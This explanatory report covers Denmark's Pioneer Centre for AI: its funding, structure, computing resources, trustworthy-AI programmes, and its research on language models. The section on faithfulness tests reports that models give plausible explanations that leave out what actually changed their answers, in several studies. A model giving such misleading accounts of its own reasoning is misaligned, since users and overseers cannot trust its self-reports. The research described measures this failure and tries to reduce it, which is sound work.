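# The Pioneer Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Copenhagen

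## What the centre is, who pays for it and how it is run

The Pioneer Centre for Artificial Intelligence is a Danish research centre headquartered in a former observatory in central Copenhagen. Five Danish universities take part, the University of Copenhagen hosts it, and the American computer scientist Serge Belongie directs it. Five foundations have committed about DKK 352 million (€47 million) to the centre for 2021 to 2034. Its researchers study basic problems in artificial intelligence, such as how to explain a model's output, and apply their methods in areas like health and climate. The centre is called P1 for short because it is the first of Denmark's four pioneer centres.

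### The scheme and the money

A pioneer centre is a long-term research centre funded jointly by the Danish National Research Foundation, a public body, and four private foundations: Carlsberg, Lundbeck, Novo Nordisk and Villum. The Ministry of Higher Education and Science started the scheme. According to the Danish National Research Foundation's *What is a Pioneer Center*, the aim was to attract the best individual researchers from around the world and set up three or four centres for basic research on major societal problems. A steering committee from the foundations chose two broad subjects, AI and climate/energy.

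The design relies heavily on each centre's leader, who comes from the global research community. The leader's task is to bring together the best Danish researchers in the field and raise their work to the highest international level. The leader gets considerable freedom and 13 years of funding, which the funders can extend. Advisory boards visit from time to time, and evaluations follow the visits.

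Thirteen years is long even for the Danish National Research Foundation, whose usual instrument, the Center of Excellence, runs for six years with a possible extension of four. The foundation's annual report, *Årsrapport 2025*, lists its own share of the funding as DKK 144 million for P1 and 70, 80 and 116 million for the other three pioneer centres, the last of which opened in June 2025. Villum Fonden's *Pioneer Centre for Artificial Intelligence* lists that foundation's share of P1 as DKK 47.5 million. That leaves roughly DKK 161 million from the Carlsberg, Lundbeck and Novo Nordisk foundations together.

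Sources differ by about half a percent on the centre's total funding. The Pioneer Centre for AI's *The Centre* gives DKK 354 million, while the Danish National Research Foundation's *Pioneer Center for Artificial Intelligence* gives DKK 352 million. The lower figure is safer to cite because the host university gives DKK 352.4 million.

The grant is large by Danish standards but small for a national centre. Over 13 years, it comes to about DKK 27 million a year, or 5.4 million for each of the five universities if they shared it equally. A new Center of Excellence with a typical grant of DKK 60 million over six years gets 10 million a year, usually at a single university. P1 has a bit less than the yearly income of three such centres, spread over five institutions.

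The research also has funding beyond the grant. The universities must also provide co-funding, which the centre's accounts to the foundation leave out, and individual researchers win separate, sometimes large, grants. The Pioneer Centre for AI's *News & Events* reported that Kasper Hornbæk, who co-leads one of the research groups, received almost DKK 30 million from the Villum foundation for work on theories of usability. This is more than P1's grant for a whole year.

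### From announcement to Observatory

The host, the University of Copenhagen, announced the centre in April 2021 in *Leading American researcher and DKK 350 million will take Danish artificial intelligence* (2021), when the funders and universities were still entering contract talks. Belongie was then a professor and vice dean at Cornell Tech in New York. He named Denmark's well-organised public data as one attraction and said the United States had no equivalent.

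The IT University of Copenhagen's research register entry, *Pioneer Centre for AI*, lists the project period as 1 July 2021 to 30 June 2034. Research started in autumn 2021 in temporary rooms in the Østerbro district. The University of Copenhagen, which hosts the centre, described the official opening on 28 March 2022 in *The Danish Pioneer Centre for AI marks its official opening*. Some pages date the opening to the end of 2021, which is roughly when work began. The university expected the old Observatory in the Botanical Garden to be ready by autumn 2022, and the centre moved there in February 2023.

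Belongie works on computer vision, the branch of AI that gets computers to interpret images. He and Pietro Perona of Caltech founded Visipedia, a visual recognition project, and received the 2025 Stibitz-Wilson Award for it. More recently, his group in Copenhagen has worked on satellite and other Earth observation data. He has also co-founded several companies and is president of the board of ELLIS, a European network for AI research.

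### Who does what

The Department of Computer Science at the University of Copenhagen is the centre's administrative home. The four partners are Aalborg University, Aarhus University, the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) and the IT University of Copenhagen (ITU). Each partner has a share of the grant to hire PhD students and postdocs and to help recruit faculty. In 2023, 14 PhD students started across the five universities and two new faculty members joined with start-up packages, according to the centre's *2023 Highlights*.

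The secretariat in Copenhagen handles finance, fundraising and communications. Michelle Cumming Løkkegaard is its chief operating officer, and its innovation and computing managers are DTU employees. The Pioneer Centre for AI's *Contact* page also lists a P1 coordinator at each partner university, so a prospective researcher in Aarhus or Aalborg has a local contact.

A National Advisory Board connects the researchers to possible users of their work. The Pioneer Centre for AI's *National Advisory Board* lists 41 members, most of them from companies, including four from the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Others come from hospitals, the Red Cross and the Danish Meteorological Institute. The members mentor PhD students and advise the leadership on partnerships. Their role does not include judging the research, so the board does not replace the visiting advisory boards that the scheme provides for.

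Seven cross-university groups, which the centre calls collaboratories, carry out the research. Each has two or three lead researchers. The table lists the leads named on the centre's home page in November 2026, with their universities.

| Collaboratory | Subject | Leads |
|---|---|---|
| Causality and Explainability | Cause and effect in data, and the reasons for a model's output | Sebastian Weichwald (Copenhagen), Aasa Feragen (DTU), Ira Assent (Aarhus) |
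| Extended Reality | Virtual and augmented reality | Kasper Hornbæk (Copenhagen), Dan Witzner Hansen (ITU), Hans Gellersen (Aarhus) |
| Fine-Grained Analysis | Telling very similar things apart, such as insect species | Mads Nielsen (Copenhagen), Thomas Moeslund (Aalborg) |
| Learning Theory and Optimisation | The mathematics of how models learn | Christian Igel (Copenhagen), Ole Winther (Copenhagen) |
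| Networks and Graphs | Data about connections, such as social ties | Roberta Sinatra (Copenhagen and ITU), Sune Lehmann Jørgensen (DTU) |
| Signals and Decoding | Sound, brain activity and other signals | Lars Kai Hansen (DTU), Zheng-Hua Tan (Aalborg) |
| Speech and Language | Language models and speech | Isabelle Augenstein (Copenhagen), Christian Hardmeier (ITU) |

Seven of the sixteen leads hold posts at the University of Copenhagen, which hosts the centre, and only Signals and Decoding has no lead there. The other partners share in the leadership, but the host has the largest role.

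The centre's stated mission is "human-centric" AI. In its *Vision*, the centre's leaders argue that universities must help develop AI to balance the influence of other interests. They adopt the motto "Nothing About Us, Without Us" and the Scandinavian tradition of participatory design, in which the people affected by a technology help to design it. The University of Copenhagen's *Pioneer Centre for AI* lists ten societal areas that the work is meant to address: health and biotechnology; climate; energy supply; crisis management; education and training; business growth; equality; public and social services; the checking of information; and security, ethics and justice.

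That list rules out very little, and it is a poor guide to what the centre actually does. The collaboratories are a better one.

The University of Copenhagen's *UCPH AI Package* describes P1 as Denmark's national centre for basic AI research, and CAISA, the National Center for AI in Society, as the body responsible for advising decision-makers. The two centres collaborate.

### Computing power

Modern AI research runs on graphics processors (GPUs), so the number a centre can use limits the research it can do. The Pioneer Centre for AI (P1) pays for reserved sections, or partitions, at three Danish computing facilities, and its *P1 Compute* describes which needs each one suits.

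General research on non-sensitive data runs on a seven-server cluster at DTU, where computing and storage are free to P1 members. Each job can use at most two GPUs and run for up to 72 hours, according to the Pioneer Centre for AI's *DTU HPC*. Research on personal data runs on a partition at the National Genome Centre that is cut off from outside networks to meet European data protection law.

The third partition is on Gefion, Denmark's first supercomputer for large AI projects. Gefion has more than 1,540 GPUs, according to the Danish Centre for AI Innovation's *An AI supercomputer for Innovation at scale*. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, one of P1's funders, is the majority owner of the company that operates it. P1 researchers helped design the machine, and P1 has a partnership with the operator. The Pioneer Centre for AI's announcement of the partnership, *Gefion Enables the Visionary Ambition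 of AI Moonshots*, mentions large model training and "critical compute infrastructure".

P1 has only a "sandbox" on the Gefion supercomputer, a small partition for getting a program ready on the hardware where it will eventually run. The Pioneer Centre for AI's *About P1 Compute Resources* puts this sandbox in the same capacity class as the DTU cluster and describes running at full scale as "a funded step of its own". This applies to Belongie's own group too. He said in the partnership announcement that it would submit a proposal to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's grant programme for Gefion.

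A newcomer can therefore expect free access for running existing models and training modest ones. Training a large model from scratch takes a separate application. Researchers with their own funding can also have P1 buy hardware for a shared partition, where they get priority and others can use the hardware when it is idle.

### How to read the counts of people and papers

In late November 2026, the Pioneer Centre for AI reported 1,408 researchers and 624 publications on its home page. The number of researchers is almost certainly not a count of staff, so it can be consistent with the Observatory's 60 work spaces.

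The most likely source of the 1,408 is the centre's online directory. A 2025 copy of the Pioneer Centre for AI's *People* lists professors, postdocs and PhD students from all five universities, as well as bachelor's students, company executives, a graphic designer, a lecturer in Australia and the centre's own project accountant. Most are affiliates, who have a formal link to the centre but are usually paid elsewhere. Under the terms in the Pioneer Centre for AI's *Affiliation*, researchers and students who are in Denmark or have a connection to Danish research apply by filling in a form, which a membership task force normally processes within a few weeks. Affiliates get invitations, computing support and the use of a hot desk. In return, the centre asks senior affiliates to give some time, for instance by mentoring students or reviewing papers.

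The figure of 1,408 therefore measures the reach of the centre's network, which has some value in a small country, but not how many people the grant employs. The centre's figures for use of the building in 2023, over 100 regular guests a week at 30 hot desks, give a better sense of daily activity. A proper staff count does exist, because the Danish National Research Foundation's *Guidelines for the budget and the financial and scientific annual report* (2023) require every pioneer centre to submit a yearly staff list with the working time each person actually spent at the centre. A prospective partner or funder could reasonably ask to see it.

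The figure of 624 is the number of items on the centre's online publication list. The first 25 entries in the Pioneer Centre for AI's *P1 Publications*, as it stood on 25 November 2026, all date from 2025, which suggests that the list runs some months behind. They include papers from leading conferences on language technology and human-computer interaction, but also workshop papers and a study protocol, which is a plan for research rather than a result. Two of the 25 are reviews of the same topic in sound detection, with nearly the same title and overlapping authors. The total averages around 115 items a year over a little more than five years, but the items vary greatly in weight.

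It is unclear how much of this work the centre paid for. The foundation tells centres to include a paper in the record they submit only if it results, wholly or partly, from the grant, but the online list may not follow the same rule. In its guidelines, the foundation also warns that automatically generated lists can contain too many or too few papers, and it leaves the centre to correct them by hand.

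A paper's funding acknowledgement, usually near the end, can show whether the centre helped pay for the work. The foundation asks authors to cite "DNRF grant number P[X]", which for this centre is P1. If a paper cites that number, the centre's money went into it, perhaps alongside other money. Listing "Pioneer Centre for AI" as an affiliation establishes only that an author has a tie to the centre. Roberta Sinatra, for example, holds a European Research Council grant to study how AI affects scientific knowledge, and a paper from that project could carry the centre's name without the centre having paid for it. A missing acknowledgement is weaker evidence, since the foundation asks for one only "whenever possible". Still, a paper with neither the acknowledgement nor the affiliation is best read as outside work, even if its author knows people at the centre.

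### Outside assessment

The scheme provides for evaluations, and P1 is more than five years into its grant, but no evaluation of P1 appears to be public. An unpublished one may exist. In 2025 the consultancy IRIS Group evaluated the Danish National Research Foundation as a whole and reached favourable conclusions, but these are not a verdict on P1.

In its strategic priorities for 2026–2030, the Danish National Research Foundation promises a "systematic evaluation" of the whole pioneer centre scheme, together with the private foundations, but gives no date. The funders would be examining a scheme they created, so the evaluation's value would depend largely on whom they appoint to do it and whether they report on each centre separately.

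Until then, the public record consists mostly of what the centre and its host have written. Each year the centre sends the foundation a scientific report of up to eight pages, which must compare its results with the goals in its research plan. Under the guidelines, the foundation is to post the annual highlights online, but the centre writes those itself. The full report is worth requesting for anyone whose money or career is at stake.

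## How the centre organises its work on trustworthy AI

The centre works on trustworthy AI through smaller groups that cut across its seven collaboratories and the universities. None of the collaboratories is devoted to the subject, which covers the explainability, fairness, robustness, privacy and accountability of AI. The three main groups are Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (TrAI), YODA (Yearning to Operationalize Democratic AI) and Participatory AI.

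The Pioneer Centre for AI's *Vision* also mentions a "novel 7-step framework" for tackling societal challenges, which the centre's website lists as the 7-Step Plan. The published descriptions of the three groups do not mention it, so it is probably a poor guide to how they work.

### How a P1 Program comes about

TrAI and Participatory AI are P1 Programs, two-year networks of affiliates with a small grant for workshops. The rules are in the centre's call for proposals, *P1 Programs*, which gives a deadline of 30 November 2025.

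Each programme has two or three directors, who must be affiliates and cannot be leads of a collaboratory, which gives other researchers a chance to set an agenda. A programme also needs 5 to 15 members, who must be affiliates too, though people can apply while their affiliation request is pending. The centre encourages a mix of career stages, universities, locations and genders, and considers members from companies, hospitals or municipalities a plus.

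Applicants make the core case for a programme in about 1,000 words, with 300 for an overview, 500 for the planned activities and 200 to explain how the topic fits the centre's collaboratories or societal areas. They add a biography of up to 200 words for each director, a list of members, a budget with a justification, any references and, optionally, 300 words of comments. The proposal must include "convincing evidence for excellence" in fields driven by machine learning. The call has no information about who chooses the winners.

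A programme can receive at most DKK 50,000 for its whole duration, about 0.014% of the DKK 352 million grant. With one or two workshops a year for two years, the maximum is DKK 12,500 to 25,000 per workshop, which can cover guests' travel, catering and a dinner. The same ceiling probably applied to earlier programmes, since the call presents P1 Programs as a new funding instrument, but the centre's pages on individual programmes give no amounts.

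The money cannot pay for research posts. Aalborg University's own AI:X labs also get DKK 50,000 for running costs, but they get four fully funded PhD positions as well. A P1 Program director who wants to run a large experiment has to find staff elsewhere, for instance through a university's share of the main grant.

A programme's grant can help its members build contacts. The P1 Arctic AI program, for instance, describes its two workshops as its "primary driver" and hopes that they will help its members win future funding. The Pioneer Centre for AI's *P1 Programs* overview lists six programmes, including TrAI, one on data privacy and one on climate and conservation. The directors of the climate and conservation programme helped organise a workshop at EurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. Eight programmes with the maximum grant would cost DKK 400,000, or about a tenth of one percent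 of the centre's own grant, so the centre risks little even if most of them produce no further work. One reasonable test of a programme is whether its members later win a larger grant together.

### Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (TrAI)

Trustworthiness has become the guiding principle of AI policy, but in its description of the TrAI programme, the Pioneer Centre for AI sees "little agreement" on how to define its dimensions technically or put them into practice. The programme's main aim is a definition that people in different fields can share. The organisers also want to find out whether a single set of metrics is possible and how far improving one dimension weakens another. For example, if a hospital deletes patients' ethnicity from its records to protect their privacy, it becomes harder to check whether a model works equally well across ethnic groups.

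The directors are Sneha Das of DTU, Pepa Atanasova of the University of Copenhagen and Rune Nyrup of Aarhus University. They and the 13 other members come from all five of the centre's universities and the University of Southern Denmark. Three members (Isabelle Augenstein, Aasa Feragen and Thomas Moeslund) lead collaboratories, which links the network to people with larger research groups. The programme is also meant to bring in clinical and industry practitioners, but so far the membership is almost entirely academic. One member also has a post at Copenhagen University Hospital, and none is listed at a company.

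The centre organises its work on trustworthy AI through a series of three workshops, which its *P1 Programs Workshop* describes as open and free to anyone working on the subject. The first took place on 3 March 2026. According to its programme, *Mapping the Trustworthy AI Landscape*, it ran from 11.30 to 16.00 and included lunch, 90 minutes of ten-minute talks and an hour of group discussion about common challenges.

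In one of the nine talks, Nirupam Gupta spoke about the Byzantine generals problem, in which some participants in a shared computation send false messages. In another, Theresia Veronika Rampisela asked whether fairness tests for recommender systems can themselves be trusted. Other speakers dealt with healthcare, marine science and human rights. Eight of the nine speakers came from Danish universities and the ninth was an independent consultant, so the list reflected little of the promised Nordic and industry links. The variety of topics supports the organisers' view that people use "trustworthy" to mean different things. It also suggests that a single definition will be hard to write, because a test for false messages and a human-rights assessment share hardly any measurements.

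TrAI has promised a "living repository" of Danish and Nordic expertise, a report or white paper with the shared definition, and, later, joint bids for funding from Horizon Europe and Innovation Fund Denmark. It has held the first workshop, and slides are online. TrAI's website still describes the repository and the white paper as aims.

### YODA and the EU AI Act

YODA has the broader aim of making the use, development and governance of AI more democratic. Sneha Das, Ahcène Boubekki and Line Clemmensen lead it. The centre classes it as a "P1 Project", so the ceiling for P1 Programs may not apply, and its public description gives no budget. Das also directs TrAI, and Clemmensen is a member of it. The descriptions of YODA and TrAI contain the same complaint about definitions in similar words, so a prospective partner could reasonably treat the two as overlapping efforts.

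The leaders want to build a consortium with lawyers, healthcare researchers, specialists in participatory design and companies, and to develop tools that its members can use. The Pioneer Centre for AI's *YODA (Yearning to Operationalize Democratic AI)* sets out four strands of research: trustworthy AI, transparent AI, alignment and democratic AI. For transparency, the leaders favour standard documents such as datasheets, which describe a dataset, and model cards, which describe a model. They see this as a shift from "regulative control" to "self-control", where whoever deploys a system shows that it meets the rules. Such documents are useful, but someone else still needs to check them because deployers have an obvious interest in describing their own systems favourably.

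Alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with human values. Because values differ between cultures, the leaders of the alignment strand think there is probably "no one-AI-fits-all". They plan to develop frameworks for aligning AI in particular uses, such as healthcare and education, within particular cultures. This mostly addresses whose values a system should follow. The project description contains little about the separate technical problem of making a system reliably follow any chosen values.

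YODA's most concrete activity is a half-day workshop on applying the EU AI Act, which the centre scheduled for 7 May 2026. The Pioneer Centre for AI's *YODA Workshop* invited engineers, compliance staff, auditors and civil society groups from sectors such as health, finance and public administration. It was due to open with a talk on the state of the law, with input from national oversight authorities. Participants would then split into three groups, on governance, on tools and validation, and on risk and safety. The questions included which metrics people use in practice and how they protect training data from tampering. The organisers promised an anonymised report of the findings and a long-term network of practitioners, but neither appears to be public yet.

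On the same day, the European Commission welcomed a political agreement to change the Act (*EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, 2026). The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and postponed the rules that mattered most to those attending.

Those rules concern high-risk systems. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. The Act lists high-risk uses like these in its Annex III. It also covers AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, which Annex I lists. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates:

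| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, including transparency rules and enforcement of the bans |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products under Annex I |

Before the change, the Annex III rules were due in August 2026, less than three months after the workshop, and the European Commission planned to have the whole Act in place by August 2027. With the delay, a YODA report on what practitioners have learned could still help companies and public bodies if it comes out well before December 2027.

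### Participatory AI

The third initiative has the most developed ideas. The Pioneer Centre for AI's *Participatory AI* describes a P1 Program for 2026–2028 that will build a Danish research network across machine learning, design, social science and human-computer interaction. The program has two planned workshops, one on theory and one on methods.

The programme builds on the framework in *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan et al., 2025), a paper with 48 authors, 44 of them at Aarhus University. The framework draws on participatory design, which grew out of projects in the 1970s between Scandinavian researchers and trade unions. Workers feared that computers would replace them or make their skills worthless, and they won a say in how employers introduced the machines. *Participatory AI* argues that AI now poses a similar threat to intellectual work. It applies five principles from participatory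 design to four challenges that AI creates for designers.

| Part of the framework | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Principle: mutual learning | Designers learn how people work, and users learn what the technology can do |
| Principle: future alternatives | People explore several possible designs and do not accept one as inevitable |
| Principle: artifact ecologies | Designers take account of the tools and habits already in place |
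| Principle: empowerment and mediation | AI is an instrument that strengthens groups as well as individuals |
| Principle: emancipatory practices and democracy | Design involves conflicts of interest, so people with less power need a voice |
| Challenge: specialisation | Data shapes a model's behaviour indirectly, which makes it hard for non-experts to contest |
| Challenge: multimodality and distributed ecosystems | Text, voice, images and sensor data pass through many systems, and people lose track of them |
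| Challenge: emergent system behaviour | Outputs vary and can surprise, so users must keep deciding what is acceptable |
| Challenge: human augmentation | Automation saves effort but can leave people fewer chances to steer and correct |

The group worked on the framework for about two years and held seven workshops in 2025. They took the principles from existing literature and do not claim that they are new. They drew the challenges from recurring difficulties in their own research.

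One of their five case studies is a participatory project with Danish high schools, in which students labelled the sentiment of sentences in Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales. The project pooled the labels from several classes, trained language models on them and gave the models back to those classes. Students therefore had to argue about what counted as a good example, and their knowledge of literature shaped the models. However, the work took time, which schools rarely have, and the community of teachers has not yet grown beyond the pilot school.

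The other cases are also modest. Five editors took part in a preliminary study of a tool that suggests where Wikipedia articles need links or rewriting. Designers who tried an AI tool for generating ideas welcomed it early in a project but set it aside once they had to choose and refine ideas. The researchers picked all five cases after settling the framework, drawing on projects that at least one of them knew, and use them as illustrations. The cases show that people can apply the framework, but they are weak evidence that it produces better systems.

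Training a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others build on, can cost more than a billion dollars. Elmqvist and colleagues accept that no form of community participation can overcome that barrier, and they concentrate on systems adapted from such models for a particular group or trade. This is a sensible place to start, but the companies that train the largest models still make most of the important choices.

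Participation can also be superficial. Elmqvist and colleagues cite earlier research warning of "participation washing", where organisers take people's time and ideas without giving them any power. They also cite a review that found most participation happens after developers have made the main technical decisions. Tech Policy Press' *Participatory AI* adds that community-led methods tend to produce small, custom systems and are hard to apply at the scale of commercial AI. Elmqvist and colleagues cite a counterexample, a project that built machine translation for more than 30 African languages with contributors who had no formal training. The P1 Program could help if its second workshop produced methods that let participants make a decision early in development.

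### Whether shared definitions change anything

The main objection to all three initiatives is that workshops and shared definitions may not change any system in use. A hospital could send staff to every TrAI meeting and still buy the same software. The call for P1 Programs does not require a programme to test or alter a deployed system, and DKK 50,000 would pay for little of that work.

The TrAI organisers start with definitions because they think the field cannot yet agree on what to measure. For example, two sellers might each tell a hospital that their diagnostic tool is fair. One has checked that its tool misses the same proportion of cancers in women as in men. The other has checked that its tool flags the same proportion of women as of men. Both may be telling the truth, but the hospital cannot compare their claims, and a contract that demands only "fairness" would not help.

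The EU's experience supports the organisers on this point, because a lack of agreed technical definitions has already held up its regulation of real systems. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements if it conforms to the harmonised standards (official technical specifications) that cover them. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in 2023. According to an October 2026 update to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the delay was one reason legislators postponed the high-risk rules. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026.

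The definition in TrAI's white paper might affect nobody unless it is adopted in a European standard, which could affect suppliers across the EU. Neither TrAI's nor YODA's description mentions the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. A funder or partner interested in deployed systems may want to ask the directors whether anyone in their networks works on the standards.

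## How its researchers test whether an AI system can be trusted

TrAI is still looking for a shared definition of trustworthy AI, but researchers at the centre have been building tests for separate parts of it for years. Some of the best documented examine a model's explanations, the opinions and facts in its answers, and its accuracy for different groups of patients. Passing any of these tests proves less than it may seem to, which matters to anyone who relies on the results to buy or regulate a system.

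### Whether an explanation is faithful

Language models usually give a fluent reason for an answer when a user asks for one. An explanation can easily sound right to the reader (be plausible) without stating what actually caused the answer (being faithful). *ICE* (2026) compared the two qualities in a simpler kind of explanation, scores that mark which input words mattered most. Across three models, how well the scores matched human judgement did not correlate with how faithful they were, so asking people whether an explanation convinces them is a poor way to test whether it is faithful.

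Testing is hard because researchers usually can't observe a model's real reasons. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) instead changed a model's input and checked whether its explanation reflected the change. The centre's grant partly funded the work. They tested versions of T5-base, a small language model by today's standards, which they had trained to give both an answer and a free-text explanation.

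In their word-insertion test, the researchers insert a word or short phrase into a question that the model has already answered, then ask it again. If the answer changes, they check whether the model's new explanation mentions the insertion. If it does not, they count the explanation as unfaithful, because it leaves out the one thing they changed.

In one example, the model was given a description of a man in a black suit playing an instrument in a symphony orchestra. It had to decide whether the statement "A tall person in a suit" followed from the description, contradicted it or did neither. The model answered "neither" and sensibly explained that not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", the model switched its answer to "contradiction", which is correct because the suit is black. But its new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", is false as a general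 claim and does not mention the colour.

To find such words, the researchers trained a second model to suggest insertions and also tried random adjectives and adverbs. With each method, they tried four candidates at each of four positions in the text. The two methods together exposed unfaithful explanations for 31–37% of all test items in e-SNLI, the dataset with the suit example. The figures were 43–52% and 49–59% in two datasets of common-sense questions, ComVE and CoS-E. The ranges cover four ways of setting up the model, for example with one network or two. No setup was consistently the most faithful. The test can detect only one kind of failure, and trying more insertions could expose more cases, so these percentages are not estimates of how often the models' explanations are unfaithful overall.

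The input reconstruction test checks whether a model's stated reasons are enough to produce its answer. If they are, the model should give the same answer when it sees those reasons in place of the original input. In ComVE, the model has to pick which of two sentences goes against common sense. Given "Giraffes have long necks" and "Monkeys have long necks", one model correctly picked the sentence about monkeys and explained, "Monkeys have short necks." The researchers then replaced the giraffe sentence with that explanation. The model should still have picked "Monkeys have long necks", but it picked its own explanation instead.

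This test exposed 23–40% of explanations in ComVE and 8–10% in e-SNLI. The e-SNLI figure is low partly because the researchers could rebuild an input only when the explanation fitted a known template, as it did for 39–45% of items. They could not build a version of the test for CoS-E.

Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a perfect score on both tests could still give unfaithful explanations. An explanation passes the word-insertion test if it contains the inserted word, even if it misdescribes what the word did. For example, "A man in a blue suit is not tall" would have passed. An explanation that fails may still be faithful, because the insertion may have made the model rely on other words, which the explanation correctly reports. The researchers expected such cases to be rare but did not check. The title of *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language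 Explanations* (2023) suggests that such tests may measure only self-consistency. They compare a model's outputs with one another, and outputs can be consistent without describing the computation that produced them.

In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), Wang and Atanasova used the word-insertion test on four newer open models, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Falcon families. They took 1,000 items from each of three datasets and made 20 insertions per item. When an insertion changed the answer, the explanation failed to mention the inserted word 54.81% of the time. This figure is not comparable with the 2023 percentages above because those are shares of all items.

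They then tried to improve the explanations. In the version that worked best, they used the model's internal attention weights to find the five input words that most influenced the answer, gave the model that list and asked it to rewrite its explanation. After three rounds, the failure rate fell to 36.02%. Some of this gain may be superficial, because the feedback lists influential words and the test checks whether the explanation includes one particular influential word.

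*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) is a PhD thesis from the same group, partly funded by the centre. It proposes a way to check how reliable existing faithfulness measures are for chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. It also includes a user study on whether evidence and explanations help people check a model's fact-checking verdicts. Sun treats usefulness as separate from faithfulness, since even a faithful explanation may not help the reader.

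### What opinions a language model expresses

Researchers often measure a model's political views by giving it a survey designed for people, but the answers depend on how they ask. Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) measured the size of this effect in *LLM Tropes*, which also circulated as *Revealing Fine-Grained Values and Opinions in Large Language Models*. The team included Belongie, the centre's director, and Isabelle Augenstein, a collaboratory lead.

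The researchers used the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that places people on an economic scale and a social one. Each prompt told the model to answer as a certain kind of person, such as someone who is 18, Danish, upper class or far left. With 21 of these personas, 20 wordings of the instruction, 62 statements and six models, the test produced 156,240 answers. Some instructions made the model choose one of four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Others let it answer freely, and the researchers used another model to sort these answers into the same categories. The sorting was 87% accurate on a sample that people had labelled.

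Political personas had the largest effect. Mixtral, one of the six models, moved to the far left or the far right depending on the persona, while Llama 2 and OLMo moved much less. Gender and class also shifted the results for almost all the models, but age and nationality had no significant effect. A male persona did not significantly move any model on the economic scale. The researchers take this as a sign that the models answer economic questions from a male point of view by default, though this is weak evidence for that.

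Llama 3 mostly agreed with the statements when it had to pick an option, but disagreed, refused or stayed neutral more often when it could write freely. In every model, the gap between the two formats was smallest for left-leaning personas. The researchers see this as support for earlier findings that language models lean left by default.

They also looked at the arguments in about 70,000 open-ended answers. They grouped sentences with nearly the same meaning and found 584 recurring arguments, which they call tropes. On social values, 32 tropes appeared whether the persona was on the far left, on the far right or in the mainstream. One was that marijuana does less harm than legal substances. A persona could therefore change a model's verdict while leaving many of its arguments the same.

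A neutral score on such a quiz does not prove that a model is neutral. Strong opinions in opposite directions can average out to the middle, and another persona or answer format may give a different score. Even a stable result across all 420 prompts would cover only the topics in the quiz, which is in English and focuses on Western politics. The six models are also old, and the researchers ran compressed versions to save computing power. The method is therefore more useful today than the scores. The number of prompts tested also matters when judging any claim that a chatbot is left-wing or right-wing.

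### How varied a model's factual claims are

In a later study, some of the same researchers turned from opinions to facts. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured "epistemic diversity", or how many different claims about the world a model makes on a topic. An earlier version was titled *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*. Knowledge collapse is a feared outcome in which less common knowledge drops out of circulation because people learn mostly from models that repeat the same few claims. The centre's grant supported three of the eight researchers.

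They tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 on 155 topics, including historical events and public figures from 12 countries. For each topic they used 200 prompts, such as a request for an essay. The 1.7 million responses went through three steps:

1. A language model split each response into single claims, about 70 million in all.
2. A program grouped claims that meant the same thing, which it judged by whether each implied the other.
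3. The researchers calculated the diversity of the groups with a measure that ecologists use for species.

The measure, called Hill–Shannon diversity, is D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. D is the effective number of different claims. Suppose a model makes four different claims about a topic. D is 4 if all four are equally common, but about 1.2 if one makes up 97% of the output and the others 1% each.

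Sample size can distort the comparison because a varied model makes many rare claims, which take longer to appear. The researchers therefore trimmed the samples until each covered about the same share of the claims its model would eventually produce.

Diversity rose from one release to the next in every model family except Qwen, whereas earlier work had found little diversity and no improvement. But every model was less diverse than an ordinary web search. The most diverse, GPT-5, scored 2,621 on average, while the top 40 Google results scored 3,110, or 18.7% more. The true gap is probably larger, because the web sample was less complete than the models' samples.

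Giving models web pages to draw on raised the average score from about 940 to about 1,600. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, possibly because they memorise more. The researchers also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles about eight countries. For five of them, the claims reflected the English articles significantly more than the local-language articles, and the reverse never happened.

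A high diversity score does not show that the claims are true, since a model that made up facts would produce many different claims and score well. Wright and colleagues say that diversity should be considered alongside accuracy and relevance, but they did not measure either. This makes the result for small models hard to interpret, because some of their extra variety could be mistakes. The study also includes no models from 2026, so it cannot show whether diversity is still rising.

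### Whether a medical model is fair to different groups

A hospital might reasonably require a diagnostic tool to make errors at the same rate for every group of patients, but the tool's results could still mean very different things for each group. In an invented example with two groups of 1,000 patients, 20% of group A and 5% of group B have a disease. In both groups, the tool detects 90% of the people who are ill (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who are healthy (its specificity).

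| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 50 |
| Correct positive results | 180 | 45 |
| False positive results | 80 | 95 |
| All positive results | 260 | 140 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 69% | 32% |

A positive result is probably right in group A but probably wrong in group B, because group B has many more healthy people for each person who is ill, and false alarms outnumber the real cases. To make positive results equally reliable while still detecting 45 of the 50 cases, the test could give only 20 false alarms in group B, a rate of about 2%. The rate in group A is 10%, so the error rates would no longer be equal.

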